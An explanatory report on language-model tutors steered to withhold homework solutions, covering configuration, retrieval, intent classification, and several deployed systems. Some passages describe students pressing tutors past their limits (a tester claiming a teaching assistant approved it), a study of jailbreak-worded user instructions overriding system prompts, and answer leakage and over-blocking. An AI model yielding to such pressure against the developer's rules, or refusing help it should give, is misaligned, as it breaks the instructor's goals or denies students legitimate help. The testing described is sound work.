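# Steering general-purpose language models toward an instructor's learning objectives instead of direct solutions

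## Why a tutor should sometimes withhold an answer it knows

General-purpose language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reply to almost any request and usually answer a homework question with a solution. Instructors and software developers can change this by giving the model standing instructions, putting other software around it, or training it further. The result is a steered tutor, a model that serves learning goals someone has set and withholds full solutions. An unrestricted chatbot is the same kind of model without instructions to withhold anything.

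Developers train models to be correct and helpful, and the most helpful-looking reply to a homework question is the answer. The instructor, however, wants the student to learn to produce that answer, and a learning objective describes what the student should be able to do without help. For this reason, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tutors built on large language models (LLMs), treats solving and teaching as separate goals. A model trained to be correct will usually give the full solution, while a good tutor often asks a guiding question or points out the mistake.

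A model told only to act as a tutor still often gives direct answers. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) gave a recent model, GPT 5.6, 150 moments when students in a university chemistry course had got stuck, and instructed it only to respond as a tutor. Direct answers appeared in 50.7% of its replies overall, and in 70% when the student had made a conceptual error.

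Most chatbot refusals concern things the chatbot should not tell anyone. A tutor, however, sometimes has to withhold an answer that the student is supposed to end up with, even though the student can see that the tutor has it. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, calls this "refusal-under-knowledge" and adds that the tutor has to stay warm and useful while doing it.

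### The assistance dilemma

Too much help and too little help can both impair learning, so a tutor has to decide when to give information and when to withhold it. The learning scientists Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. Ahtisham and colleagues give an example that shows both failures.

In one chemistry problem, a student has to find how many atoms of the heavier isotope are in a cobalt sample containing two isotopes, with atomic masses of 58.9332 and 59.9338. The student guesses that the sample's average mass is greater than both isotope masses, which is impossible. When instructed only to act as a tutor, the model wrote out the equation and every remaining step. When also instructed to guide the student and not give the answer, it asked how to write the two fractions but did not explain what was wrong with the guess. The tutor used in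 the course, which had much more detailed instructions, supplied only the fact the student was missing, that an average lies between the two values, and then asked how to use it.

The argument for withholding an answer rests on productive struggle. A student who gets stuck has found a gap in what they know, and they often learn by working to close it. The evidence that Ahtisham and colleagues review includes work on "productive failure", in which students who struggle with a problem before being taught the method can come to understand the method better, depending on how well somebody supports the struggle. The same literature uses "wheel-spinning" for unproductive struggle, in which a student practices at length and never masters the skill. For example, a student who steps through a faulty program by hand for ten minutes and finds where it goes wrong has struggled productively, while one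 who spends an hour changing characters at random has been wheel-spinning.

In the chemistry course, the chance that a stuck student's next message would be fully correct was 39.7% at the first stuck message and 18.8% at the sixth or later. The delay may not have caused this drop, since the students still stuck at the sixth message may have known less to begin with, but the figures suggest that a tutor that always responds with questions will leave some students stuck. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes how much help to give as a central dispute between advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery. It argues that neither side is likely to win outright, because the right amount of help depends on the instructional goal and on what the student already knows relative to that goal.

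### Scaffolding

Teachers' standard answer to the dilemma is to adjust help to the learner and then take it away, which is called scaffolding. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding*, traces the term to a 1976 paper by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross about a tutor helping a child put together a wooden pyramid puzzle. The tutor watches what the child can do, helps with the rest, then watches again and helps less.

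VanLehn et al. (2007) describe an earlier study of puzzle-building by Wood and Middleton, in which children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Instead of adjusting their help, three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it. Wood and Middleton called this approach "disastrous". Giving a student a worked solution from a chatbot is fairly close to it.

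Pea insists that fading, the removal of support, is part of the definition of scaffolding. He calls support that never fades distributed intelligence, in which the person and the tool accomplish the task together and it may be meaningless to ask whether the person could do it alone. This is generally fine, since plenty of work is impossible without computers. But when an instructor has written a learning objective for a skill, it does matter whether students can perform it alone, and a chatbot that repairs every program they write doesn't help show whether they can.

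### Gaming the system

Scaffolding assumes that students want to learn, but students with a deadline sometimes want only to finish. Designers of tutoring software met this problem decades before language models. Baker, Corbett and colleagues named it "gaming the system" in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), which means exploiting regularities in the software's feedback and help to get correct answers and move forward without thinking about the material. A student might click for help repeatedly until the software displays the answer, or type 1, 2, 3, 4 until it accepts one of them. Baker and colleagues distinguish this from cheating because the student breaks no rule.

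Observers watched 70 middle-school students use a mathematics tutor and recorded each student's behavior in 20-second windows. They saw 24% of the students gaming the tutor at least once, meaning that they exploited its hints and feedback to get answers, though gaming took up only about 3% of the time. The eight students who gamed most averaged 44% on the test afterward, against 78% for those never seen gaming. Some of that gap reflects prior knowledge, because the eight had known far less beforehand. A group of 24 non-gaming students who had started about as low averaged 68%, still well above the eight, but the difference was only marginally significant with so few students (p = 0.10). Across all the students, gaming predicted lower scores even after adjustment for prior knowledge and general achievement, while chatting with neighbors or staring into space did not reliably predict scores.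 This evidence is correlational, and students who game may differ from the rest in ways the pre-test missed.

Asking students to stop had little effect. Baker recalls in a later retrospective, *Gaming the System*, that a student told by a teacher to stop would typically resume as soon as the teacher walked away.

Students don't need to game an unrestricted chatbot, because their first request gets the answer that used to take a dozen clicks. A steered tutor gives them a reason to game it again, this time through conversation. For example, one of the scripted characters that Pisan uses for testing tries to get past the limits by claiming that a teaching assistant said it was fine.

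### What the developer, the instructor and the student can each set

The developer of a tutoring product chooses the model, decides what software surrounds it, and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the student's first message. Companies that train models generally intend these instructions to outrank the student's. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks the platform (OpenAI itself) first, then the developer, then the user. Developers and users can change most guidelines within limits that OpenAI sets. The first Model Spec, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing the Model Spec* in 2024, illustrates this ranking with a tutor. The developer tells the model to give a ninth-grade algebra student hints but no full solution, and that instruction takes precedence if the student wants something that conflicts with it. The Model Spec describes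 what OpenAI trains for, but Pisan argues that a prompt alone does not make a capable model withhold answers reliably when a frustrated student pressures it.

The instructor decides what the tutor is for. An instructor who writes the system prompt is also the developer. Other instructors can change only the settings the product offers, which usually include the learning objectives and the course material. Retrieval software finds relevant passages in that material and adds them to what the model reads before it answers. In the tutor that Pisan built for two undergraduate data structures courses, the instructor can also turn on a setting that allows full solutions, except on topics for which the student is taking an exam.

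The student controls the messages and, more importantly, whether to use the tutor at all. Anyone can paste the same problem into an unrestricted chatbot, and a tutor that refuses too often sends its students there. Pisan concedes that students can bypass the tutor and aims only to make the steered tutor the easiest option. He therefore counts over-blocking, which means refusing or cutting help that the student should have received, as a failure in his tests.

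### One message, followed through the system

A single example will serve from here on. A programming student has to write a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain it. The variables `lo` and `hi` mark the two ends of the part still to search. The student pastes this:

```
lo, hi = 0, len(a) - 1
while lo < hi:
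    mid = (lo + hi) // 2
    if a[mid] == target:
        return mid
    elif a[mid] < target:
        lo = mid + 1
    else:
        hi = mid - 1
return -1
```

and writes "just fix it, it's due tonight". The code fails to find 5 in the list [1, 3, 5]:

- `lo = 0`, `hi = 2`: the middle element is 3, which is less than 5, so `lo` becomes 2.
- `lo = 2`, `hi = 2`: the test `lo < hi` is false, so the loop ends before it has looked at the 5.

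Changing `<` to `<=` fixes the error. The instructor's learning objective is that the student can write a binary search that checks every remaining candidate, and can find an error like this one by tracing a small case. The example is deliberately difficult for a tutor because the full solution is one character long, so even a hint without code can easily reveal it. Pisan's tutor obeyed a ban on code but identified the incorrect comparison sign in a sentence, which Pisan counted as giving the answer. Answer leakage is the general term for a reply that reveals a solution the tutor was meant to withhold.

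In a fully built steered tutor, the message meets five stages.

1. Configuration comes before the student types anything. The developer or instructor writes the system prompt, states the learning objective and loads the course material.
2. Classification assigns the message to a type of request, so that the tutor can handle each type differently. This one is a demand for a solution, but it also contains a real attempt at the problem.
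3. Decomposition splits the problem into smaller questions. One might be: when `lo` and `hi` are both 2, how many elements are left to check?
4. The help limit fixes how far the tutor may go on this turn. It relies on a hint ladder, an ordered list of kinds of help that runs from encouragement up to the full solution (Pisan's has eight rungs), and the highest rung allowed on a given turn is the help ceiling.
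5. The reply check inspects the draft before the student sees it. Ordinary code can search for a pasted solution. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's reply against a written rubric, can look for a solution given away in prose.

Real systems vary in complexity. Pisan lists a dozen steps per turn, including a spending cap and a check for an exam in progress, while many simpler tutors consist of little more than a system prompt. Developers can also retrain the model so that it tends to withhold answers on its own, in which case some of this work is done before students use the tutor.

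### Two questions for the evidence

Whether a tutor withholds answers and whether withholding helps students learn are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the other. A tutor that replied to every message with "what do you think?" would never reveal a solution, but it might teach nobody anything. A student who is given the answer might still learn from reading `<=` and seeing why it is right. Adak and colleagues make the more general point that keeping to a help limit is not evidence that the learner benefits.

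It is cheap to test whether a tutor withholds answers. A developer can have a language model play a student who presses the tutor for the answer, and have an LLM judge score the replies. With scripted messages instead of a simulated student, a full round of Pisan's tests takes about two dozen turns and costs less than a dollar. Testing whether students learn is much more expensive, because it requires real students and a test they take without the AI. Scores from practice with the tutor are not a reliable substitute. In a randomized experiment in Turkish high schools, an unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores but lowered later exam scores.

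Researchers usually report effects on such tests in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of scores among students, so they can compare exams with different scales. If an exam has an SD of 15 points, an effect of 0.2 SD is 3 points.

Most studies so far evaluate the quality of the tutoring, which is easier to measure than later outcomes. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated tutoring quality and only 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. Pisan claims no learning result, but plans a controlled trial in which students will take a test without the tutor two weeks after the unit.

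## Giving the model the instructor's objectives

On every turn, the tutor's software puts together one text, which the model uses to write its reply. The text usually begins with the system prompt, followed by any course passages the software has looked up, the conversation so far and the student's new message. The model has no separate place to keep an instructor's goals, so short of retraining it, instructors steer it by changing what goes into this text.

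### What an instructor can supply

The minimum is a statement of goals and forbidden kinds of help. Depending on the product, instructors can also add course material, reference solutions, common errors, a list of concepts the class hasn't reached, and a record of what the student has done so far. For the binary search assignment, a short configuration might look like this:

```
GOAL: The student can write a binary search that checks every
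  remaining candidate, and can find an error by tracing a small case.
ALLOWED: Ask for a trace. Explain a concept. Point out a wrong step
  in the student's trace.
FORBIDDEN: Writing or correcting the student's code. Identifying the
  faulty line or symbol, in code or in words.
NOT YET TAUGHT: recursion, the bisect module.
REFERENCE SOLUTION (never show): the loop test is lo <= hi.
COMMON ERROR: lo < hi skips the last candidate. Searching for 5 in
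  [1, 3, 5] exposes it.
STUDENT RECORD: Has traced loops with one index, never with two.
IF ASKED FOR THE FIX: Acknowledge the deadline, then ask one question
  about the small case.
```

- `GOAL` gives the model a basis for choosing what to ask. Any working program would satisfy a bare request to help with binary search, but this goal calls for questions about tracing.
- `ALLOWED` leaves the tutor something useful to do. A configuration that contains only bans invites over-blocking.
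- `FORBIDDEN` covers words as well as code, because a sentence can leak this fix too.
- `NOT YET TAUGHT` keeps out help that the student can't follow or that bypasses the exercise. Python's `bisect` module does most of a binary search by itself.
- `REFERENCE SOLUTION` lets the model compare the student's code with a correct version instead of working one out. It also puts the answer into the text the model writes from, which makes leakage easier.
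- `COMMON ERROR` supplies a likely diagnosis and a test case that exposes the error.
- `STUDENT RECORD` sets the starting level. This student may need help keeping track of two indices before the trace is any use.
- `IF ASKED FOR THE FIX` prepares the model for "just fix it, it's due tonight".

The bans can stay the same all semester. Most of the other lines change with the assignment, so someone has to write them each week or the software has to find them in the course files.

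### CodeHelp and its three prompts

CodeHelp, a web application for programming students, was one of the first tutors of this kind to run in a real course. Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues (2023) explain that they split the work among three prompts because the models of the time could not reliably follow all the instructions in a single prompt. A request went through the following steps.

1. The student filled in a form with separate fields for the programming language, the relevant code, the error message and the question. The form gave the model more context than a free chat box would, and it gave students practice in asking technical questions.
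2. A first prompt asked a model whether the request lacked any critical information. The model had to give its reasoning or summarize the request before its verdict, a technique that tends to make verdicts more accurate. If something was missing, the student saw a request for clarification above an attempted answer. Students always got the attempt, so a mistaken verdict could not trap them in a series of clarifications.
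3. The software added the instructor's "avoid set", a list of keywords to keep out of replies. For example, an instructor who wants students to add up a list with a loop can ban Python's `sum()` function, which does it in one call.
4. The main prompt asked for an explanation of the problem and the concepts behind it, and forbade example code and corrected versions of the student's program. The software also attached a sentence to the student's own question: "Please do not write any example code in your response." It then generated two replies and kept the better one, scoring them on whether they contained a block of code or a banned keyword.
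5. If the better reply still contained a code block, a third prompt had a model rewrite it without one. Simply deleting the block would have left sentences referring to code that was no longer there.

This process removes blocks of code, but a reply can also give away a solution in a sentence. In one of the published examples, a student's function calls `word.remove(character)`, but strings have no `remove` method. CodeHelp's reply explained the error and then gave the entire fix, `word.replace(character, '')`, in the middle of a sentence. A reply telling our binary search student to use `<=` would also get through.

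Liffiton and colleagues ran CodeHelp for 12 weeks in an introductory course that 52 students completed. About half the class used it each week. Of the 45 students who answered a survey, 80% agreed that it had helped them complete their work and 63% that it had helped them learn the material, but the study did not measure learning. The instructor, who co-wrote the paper, felt that CodeHelp had not given away answers.

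The avoid set was added partway through the semester, after CodeHelp had confused and frustrated some students by suggesting methods the class hadn't covered. The instructor found that listing those methods largely solved the problem. The avoid set is a crude control because it works on keywords and someone has to notice each unwanted method first, but an instructor can change it in a minute without editing a prompt.

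### Retrieval and labeled course files

CodeHelp gave its model almost no information about the course beyond the avoid set. Two designs published in 2026 use retrieval to give the model the course material.

A typical retrieval system splits the course documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the student's message in the same way and picks the closest passages. In *Tutor, Not Solver*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe PeteChat, a tutor for a Python course at Purdue University that rewrites the student's message before this search. This helps because students' messages often make poor search queries. A message like "just fix it, it's due tonight" doesn't resemble anything in a lecture on binary search, but a query about the loop condition of a binary search would find the right slide.

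But retrieval selects passages by relevance, and the most relevant passage for a homework question may be its solution. The two teams handle this problem differently.

In *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor*, Happe, Fuchß and colleagues (2026) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology describe a tutor they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for an online course in which 14- to 16-year-olds learn programming and data analysis by investigating why bee colonies collapse. They labeled the material in each course file with headings for tasks, hints, explanations, encouragement, misconceptions and solutions, and marked the solutions "do not show". For a task to write a function that checks whether a number is even, the file includes a hint about the modulo operator `%` and a hidden solution, `return n % 2 == 0`. The system prompt restricts the model to these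 files and instructs it to guide students toward a listed solution without revealing it. A teacher can add a topic by writing another labeled file.

Happe and colleagues do all of this through prompts and file structure, without training the model. This makes the tutor easy to copy, but once the search has returned a hidden solution, the solution stays hidden only if the model follows its instructions.

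PeteChat limits its help more strictly while an assignment is active. Instructors tag assignments when they upload them, and the software compares each student message with the tagged assignments and their submission dates. If the message matches an active assignment, PeteChat is meant to refuse a complete solution, give hints that follow the instructor's method and display a reminder about academic integrity. If the student persists, it offers to explain the underlying concepts or suggests office hours. For other questions, including those about past assignments, it still gives hints first and cites the course documents.

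PeteChat's instructor dashboard also has settings for tone and for how readily the software treats a message as part of an active assessment. Staff can upload new announcements or grading rubrics, which become searchable within minutes, and check how often replies cite course documents.

Li and colleagues based these controls partly on an earlier version of PeteChat that had no such limits. They classified 142 messages that students wrote in fall 2025 while preparing for an exam, debugging homework or working on a project. Students asked directly for an answer in 7.0% of the messages. They tested what the system would do in 13.4% of messages overall and 22.0% of those in the homework conversations. The tutor sometimes gave full solutions. None of the messages built on a hint, but the tutor had no instructions to give hints and may not have offered many.

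The published evidence on both tutors is limited. For PeteChat, Li and colleagues interviewed two teaching assistants, an interface designer and one of the system's developers, but report no student data collected after the redesign. The teaching assistants wanted the tutor to explain error messages instead of repairing code. They had seen homework scores rise, often above 95%, while exam performance fell, and they blamed heavy use of chatbots.

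In Karlsruhe, 13 people tried the tutor for 30 to 45 minutes. Six were teachers or trainee teachers, and the seven learners averaged almost 24 years old, so we can learn little from the trial about 14-year-olds. Happe and colleagues report that participants gave the tutor 4.6 out of 5 for ease of use but only 3.7 for usefulness (3.4 among learners). Some found its answers too generic or cautious, and some were frustrated when it refused to answer directly. People in both projects were unsure what to ask and requested example questions.

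Happe and colleagues also go too far when they write that restricting the model to course files "eliminates hallucinations", meaning invented facts. They kept no conversation logs, so they could not check for invented facts or leaked solutions. Li and colleagues warn that a model can still produce plausible errors when given the right documents.

None of these designs makes much use of the student's record. CodeHelp handled each request independently, and Liffiton and colleagues left tracking each student's mastery of topics to future work. The Karlsruhe tutor stores only the current conversation, partly so that students could use it without logging in. The `STUDENT RECORD` line in the sample configuration is therefore a desirable addition, not a standard feature.

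### The AI companies' own study modes

Most students will never use a tutor that their instructor configured, but many already have a chatbot with a learning mode. AI companies decide how these modes teach, and students usually decide whether to use them.

OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. *Introducing study mode* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as a set of system instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and learning specialists. The instructions call for guiding questions, hints and checks of understanding. OpenAI chose instructions over training because it could revise them quickly, accepting that the model would sometimes behave inconsistently. It planned to train this teaching behavior into its main models later.

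By autumn 2026, study mode was available on every ChatGPT plan and with every model. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, students turn it on by typing `@study` and choosing it from a menu, and turn it off by deleting the label. OpenAI acknowledges that the mode may still sometimes give a direct answer.

When study mode launched, nobody could lock a student into it. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* reported, citing OpenAI, that ChatGPT had no parental control for this. Administrators of some ChatGPT Edu workspaces, which universities run for their own members, can now require study mode in regular conversations, and the switch for it then disappears. The requirement does not cover Projects, which group conversations and files, or custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. Administrators control the setting, so an individual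 instructor would have to ask them to turn it on.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI applies automatically to accounts it identifies as belonging to teenagers. When a student seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, this version can redirect them to study mode. Teenagers or their parents can also schedule hours when study mode is on by default.

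Adding an instructor's objectives to study mode is harder than turning it on. A student can upload a syllabus or worksheet and ask study mode to work from it, but then the student chooses the objectives. An instructor can write objectives into a custom GPT, but study mode doesn't work there, so the instructor has to write the tutoring instructions too.

OpenAI is also replacing custom GPTs with plugins, which can combine reusable instructions with connected apps, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. For affected business customers, OpenAI stopped the creation of new GPTs on October 26, 2026 and plans to retire existing ones on December 11, with later dates for some. Universities follow separate notices. Instructors who built a tutor as a custom GPT will have to move it and test it again.

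Anthropic's learning mode for Claude works similarly from the student's side. It first appeared in Claude's Projects feature. There, eWeek's *Claude AI Goes to College With Anthropic's New Education-Specific Learning Mode* reported, Claude asked questions instead of giving direct answers and asked students for evidence for their conclusions. Anthropic then opened the mode to all users as one of several response styles. According to a University of Pittsburgh guide, users pick Learning from a menu that also offers Concise, Formal and the default, Normal. Styles change how the model responds, so the mode probably also relies on added instructions.

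Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a Learning style in which it occasionally stops and marks a place for the user to write five to ten lines of code, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. For the binary search assignment, it could leave the loop to the student.

Educators Technology (2026) notes that the university version of Claude adds connections to course materials and to learning management systems, the software universities use to run courses. These connections give the model content to work from, but it is unclear whether a university can also lock the Learning style on. For schools, Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026) describes a direct link to the academic standards of all 50 states. The link gives the model access to official objectives, but the tool is for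 teachers.

Google added Guided Learning to its Gemini chatbot in August 2025. It drew on LearnLM, a group of models Google had trained for teaching, whereas OpenAI began with instructions. At launch, students chose whether to use this mode, too.

### Why a prompt alone is fragile

A system prompt is the quickest way to give a model objectives and the easiest to revise. It is also unreliable, partly because its goals compete. The Karlsruhe prompt calls for "clear, concise answers" and later forbids giving out solutions, but the clearest and most concise answer to many homework questions is the solution. CodeHelp's main prompt told the model to answer any command with an error, but also to be encouraging and help the student work out the problem. In one published example, a student typed only a command to write a loop, and the model outlined how to write it.

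Newer models can follow longer and more complicated instructions than the GPT-3.5 models behind CodeHelp, but they still have to balance competing goals. In the cobalt problem, GPT 5.6 withheld the answer as instructed, but it also withheld the one fact the student needed.

The student's messages add to the difficulty because the instructor writes the prompt only once, while the student can keep writing, and each new message may push the model toward a direct answer. Liffiton and colleagues expected replies to become less reliable with every extra round, so they didn't allow follow-up questions in CodeHelp. They admit that this is a real drawback, because confused students often need to ask follow-up questions.

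Even in a single exchange, some models follow the user over the system prompt. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight openly available models pairs of incompatible instructions, one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. For example, one might ask for a bulleted list and the other for a numbered list. Given only one instruction, every model followed it more than 94% of the time. When the two conflicted, the models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of replies, depending on the model.

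Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the lowest figure. When the researchers worded the user's instruction as a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its rules, both Llama models in the study followed the system prompt in 2% of cases or fewer. The largest of the three Gemma 4 models, from Google, reliably followed it under every wording. These tests used simple rules about format and style, so they don't measure how often a tutor would give in to a student. But they show that the choice of model can make a large difference even with the same prompt. They also suggest that CodeHelp's designers may have been wise to attach the ban on code to the student's question, because a model that tends to follow the user then gets the rule in the user's message too.

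A prompt that works with one model may therefore fail with its successor. Liffiton and colleagues found no prompt that made the cheaper GPT-3.5 model reliably remove code from a reply, while a more expensive GPT-3.5 model did so in nearly all cases. Models now change often. Between September 29 and October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced the rollout of three models to its business customers, and two of the models also went to universities. A tutor's behavior can change even when the instructor hasn't edited the prompt. Running a fixed set of difficult student messages after every change of model or prompt, as cheaply as Pisan does, would catch some of these failures.

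## Working out what the student is asking for

A system prompt gives the model the same instructions for every message, but students ask for different kinds of help. One wants to know what a loop condition is, another wants to know why a program crashes, and another wants the homework done. Intent classification assigns each message a label from a fixed list. The software then uses the label to choose which prompt to give the model, which course files to search, or whether to have a person answer instead.

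The tutor described in *ACE-TA* (2026) uses a simple method to identify what the student is asking for. A small language model reads the message and must output exactly one of four labels: Conceptual Q&A, Quiz Generator, Code Tutor or Unknown. The software then passes the message to the matching part of the system, where a larger model writes the reply.

A tutor that withholds answers also needs labels that help it decide how much help to give. Savelka, Denny and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Efficient Classification of Student Help Requests in Programming Courses* that a tutor asked to write assignment code could restate the task more simply or ask what is unclear, while a student with a bug could get a targeted hint. Both types of request are common. Sheese, Liffiton and colleagues (2023) found in *Patterns of Student Help-Seeking When Using a Large Language Model-Powered Programming Assistant*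 that 48% of an average student's requests to CodeHelp were about debugging, 38% were about how to make a program do something, and only 9% were about understanding a concept.

The software can get the label by asking the student, by applying rules to the wording, or by having a language model read the message.

### Asking the student

In *CodeAid*, Kazemitabaar, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant they ran for a semester in a C programming course with about 700 students. Students chose one of five functions before typing anything. Each function had its own prompt and opened only the input boxes it needed.

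| Function | What the student enters | What comes back | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Question | A question | A short explanation | 38% |
| Question from Code | A question and some code | An answer about that code | 28% |
| Help Fix Code | Faulty code and what it should do | Suggested changes, without the fixed program | 23% |
| Explain Code | Code | An explanation of each line | 5.5% |
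| Help Write Code | What the program should do | An outline in pseudo-code (structured plain language) | 4% |

Letting students choose a function removes the need for a classifier, and the software can request the relevant information from the start. But a student's choice doesn't reliably show what they want. In a sample of 1,749 CodeAid requests, researchers found 185 direct requests for code. Students had sent 73 of these through General Question, which was meant for concepts, and those 73 made up about a tenth of the General Question requests in the sample. CodeAid was designed to withhold solutions in every function, so students gained little by picking the wrong one. Students could easily exploit a tutor that relaxed its limits for anything submitted as a conceptual question.

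Choosing a function and filling in boxes takes effort, as does completing CodeHelp's request form. The instructors Kazemitabaar and colleagues interviewed liked this because it makes students think about what they are asking. Some students preferred ChatGPT's single text box. In an anonymous survey of 200 students after the course, 57% said they had used ChatGPT even though the course prohibited it. They also had other reasons for using it, including longer inputs and fuller answers, so the menu doesn't explain all of this use.

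A compromise is to let the student choose and have the software check the choice. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes a course assistant in which students pick homework, practice or general mode. If a message in another mode resembles a stored homework problem, the software tells the student to switch to homework mode, which gives hints instead of answers. Across three courses, 53.79% of 12,060 conversations were in homework mode. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many students chose the mode unprompted or how accurately the software detected homework problems.

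### Inferring the request with rules

In *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026) wrote rules to work out what a student is asking for, because they had no budget for commercial models and wanted to be able to trace every decision. Their assistant answers questions in French about dimensional modeling, a way of designing databases for decision-makers. It recognizes five intents: define, explain, illustrate, compare and identify, where the student describes a concept and wants its name.

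For each intent, the software adds up points for signals in the question:

- 3 for an action verb associated with the intent
- 2 for a logical connector
- 4 for a discourse marker, a phrase that signals what the speaker is doing
- 5 for a matching sentence pattern

If exactly one intent reaches 3 points, the software accepts it, so a matching verb is enough on its own but a connector is not. If no intent reaches 3, or several do, a language model chooses the intent. The intent determines which kinds of course passage the software retrieves, and a language model turns those passages into an answer.

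Brisson and colleagues also searched the course material using only the student's question, without a label. The required kind of passage appeared among the top 15 results 89% of the time for definitions, 58% for explanations and 14% for comparisons. A search by similarity finds text on the right topic, but it cannot detect that the student wants two concepts compared.

The rules themselves did less well. On 195 real questions from 24 students, they failed to assign an intent to 133 (68%), although 37 of these messages were off-topic or social and needed no label. When the rules produced both an intent and a course concept, both were right 73% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 60% of the time, but it labeled 95% of the questions. The rules' worst gap was in requests for an explanation, which made up 44% of real questions and of which they identified only 9%.

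The researchers' 96 test questions, written by the instructor, had not revealed this problem. On those questions, the rules scored 66 out of 100 for detecting intent and Gemini scored 60, a difference that could easily be chance. On the students' questions, the rules scored 62 and Gemini scored 81. Students evidently don't phrase their requests the way an instructor expects.

Running the rules first and using Gemini only for unclear cases saved about a third of the calls to Gemini. It also scored lower than Gemini alone (63.5 against 67.8 for getting both intent and concept right), because the rules sometimes gave a wrong answer where Gemini would have given the right one. The rules are fast and free, and anyone can see how they produced a label. But none of the five intents covers a student who wants the work done for them, so this test provides little evidence about the request that a steered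 tutor most needs to recognize.

### Having a language model read the message

Jaipersaud, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Decomposed Prompting to Answer Questions on a Course Discussion Board*, had a version of GPT-3 sort forum questions from a machine learning course. Their four types depend on what someone would need in order to answer:

- Conceptual questions need no course material, so the model can answer them directly.
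- Homework questions need the assignment instructions.
- Logistics questions need the syllabus.
- "Not answerable" questions, such as whether today's office hours are canceled, go to the staff.

The prompt described the types and gave 31 labeled examples. The model labeled 56 of 69 questions correctly (81%). With so few questions, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 89%. The researchers appear to have compared several prompts on the same questions and reported the best, which would bias the 81% slightly upward. Renaming the types a, b, c and d lowered accuracy to 70%.

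For a tutor, the most worrying mistake is labeling a homework question as something else, which happened to 7 of the 34 homework questions. Jaipersaud and colleagues built an answering prompt only for conceptual questions. Instructors judged 20 of its 28 answers to be bad, 3 of them because the question was really about homework. Most of the bad answers had other causes, such as factual errors, so better classification would have fixed only a few.

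Savelka and colleagues ran a much larger test on 1,659 CodeHelp requests. Given only the instructions written for human raters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each labeled about 82% correctly, but GPT-4 missed about half of the requests to understand a concept. After further training on 423 labeled requests, GPT-3.5 reached 92% and agreed with the human labels about as well as two human raters agreed with each other. Using it for a semester would have cost less than $30.

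These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. It is hard to say how much better, because people often disagree about the right label. The three staff members who labeled Jaipersaud and colleagues' initial 72 forum questions disagreed on at least 27 of them.

In *How Do I ...?*, Neagu, Messer and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty when 11 language models and three people labeled students' questions using four published sets of categories. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the same questions, kappa was 0.47 among the people and 0.53 among the models. The higher figure doesn't mean the models were right more often, since they may share the same mistakes.

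Agreement on labels also depends on the categories. StudyChat, a collection of students' chatbot conversations, uses broad categories such as writing requests, editing requests and conceptual questions. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 between a language model's labels and human labels for StudyChat.

But broad categories can hide the difference that matters most. One category used by Neagu and colleagues covers both "can you go through all steps of ..." and "can u do it". The first student may want to understand the method, while the second seems to want the work done. A single label also works poorly when a message contains several requests. Our binary search student pasted a serious attempt and demanded a fix, so labeling the message either "attempt" or "demand for a solution" would leave out half of it. Pisan's classifier handles this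 better because it reports separately whether the message contains code the student has tried to write.

### CourseAssist

Feng, Liu and Ghosal (2024) built CourseAssist, a complete tutor that adds intent classification, question decomposition and retrieval of course material to GPT-4. They wanted students to write freely instead of filling in a form like CodeHelp's, which they considered cumbersome. The student's intent determines when the system searches the course material and what it looks for.

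To test CourseAssist, researchers took 50 questions from a forum for a programming languages course, 33 about homework and 17 about concepts from the lectures. They rewrote every question to make it clearer and shorter, then had CourseAssist and plain GPT-4 answer it. A course instructor scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on three criteria. One of these, "appropriateness", meant that the answer promoted learning, for example by giving a hint instead of a solution. The researchers ran the whole test twice and averaged the scores.

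| Criterion | Plain GPT-4 | CourseAssist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.92 | +0.21 |
| Appropriateness | 0.82 | 1.00 | +0.18 |
| Usefulness | 0.83 | 0.91 | +0.08 |

An appropriateness score of 1.00 means the instructor gave full marks to every answer in both runs. Feng and colleagues credit intent classification and "post-processing steps" for this. They may be right, but this test can't establish that because CourseAssist differed from plain GPT-4 in several ways at once. Retrieval alone might explain the gain in accuracy, and a short instruction to give hints might explain much of the gain in appropriateness. They would have needed to remove one component at a time to find out.

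The components are also hard to judge or copy because the paper doesn't list the intents, explain how the system splits a question, or report how often the classifier was right. Rewriting the questions probably made classification easier too, since it removed the vague wording that real students use. Students are also unlikely to post many last-minute demands for a fix on a forum that staff will read.

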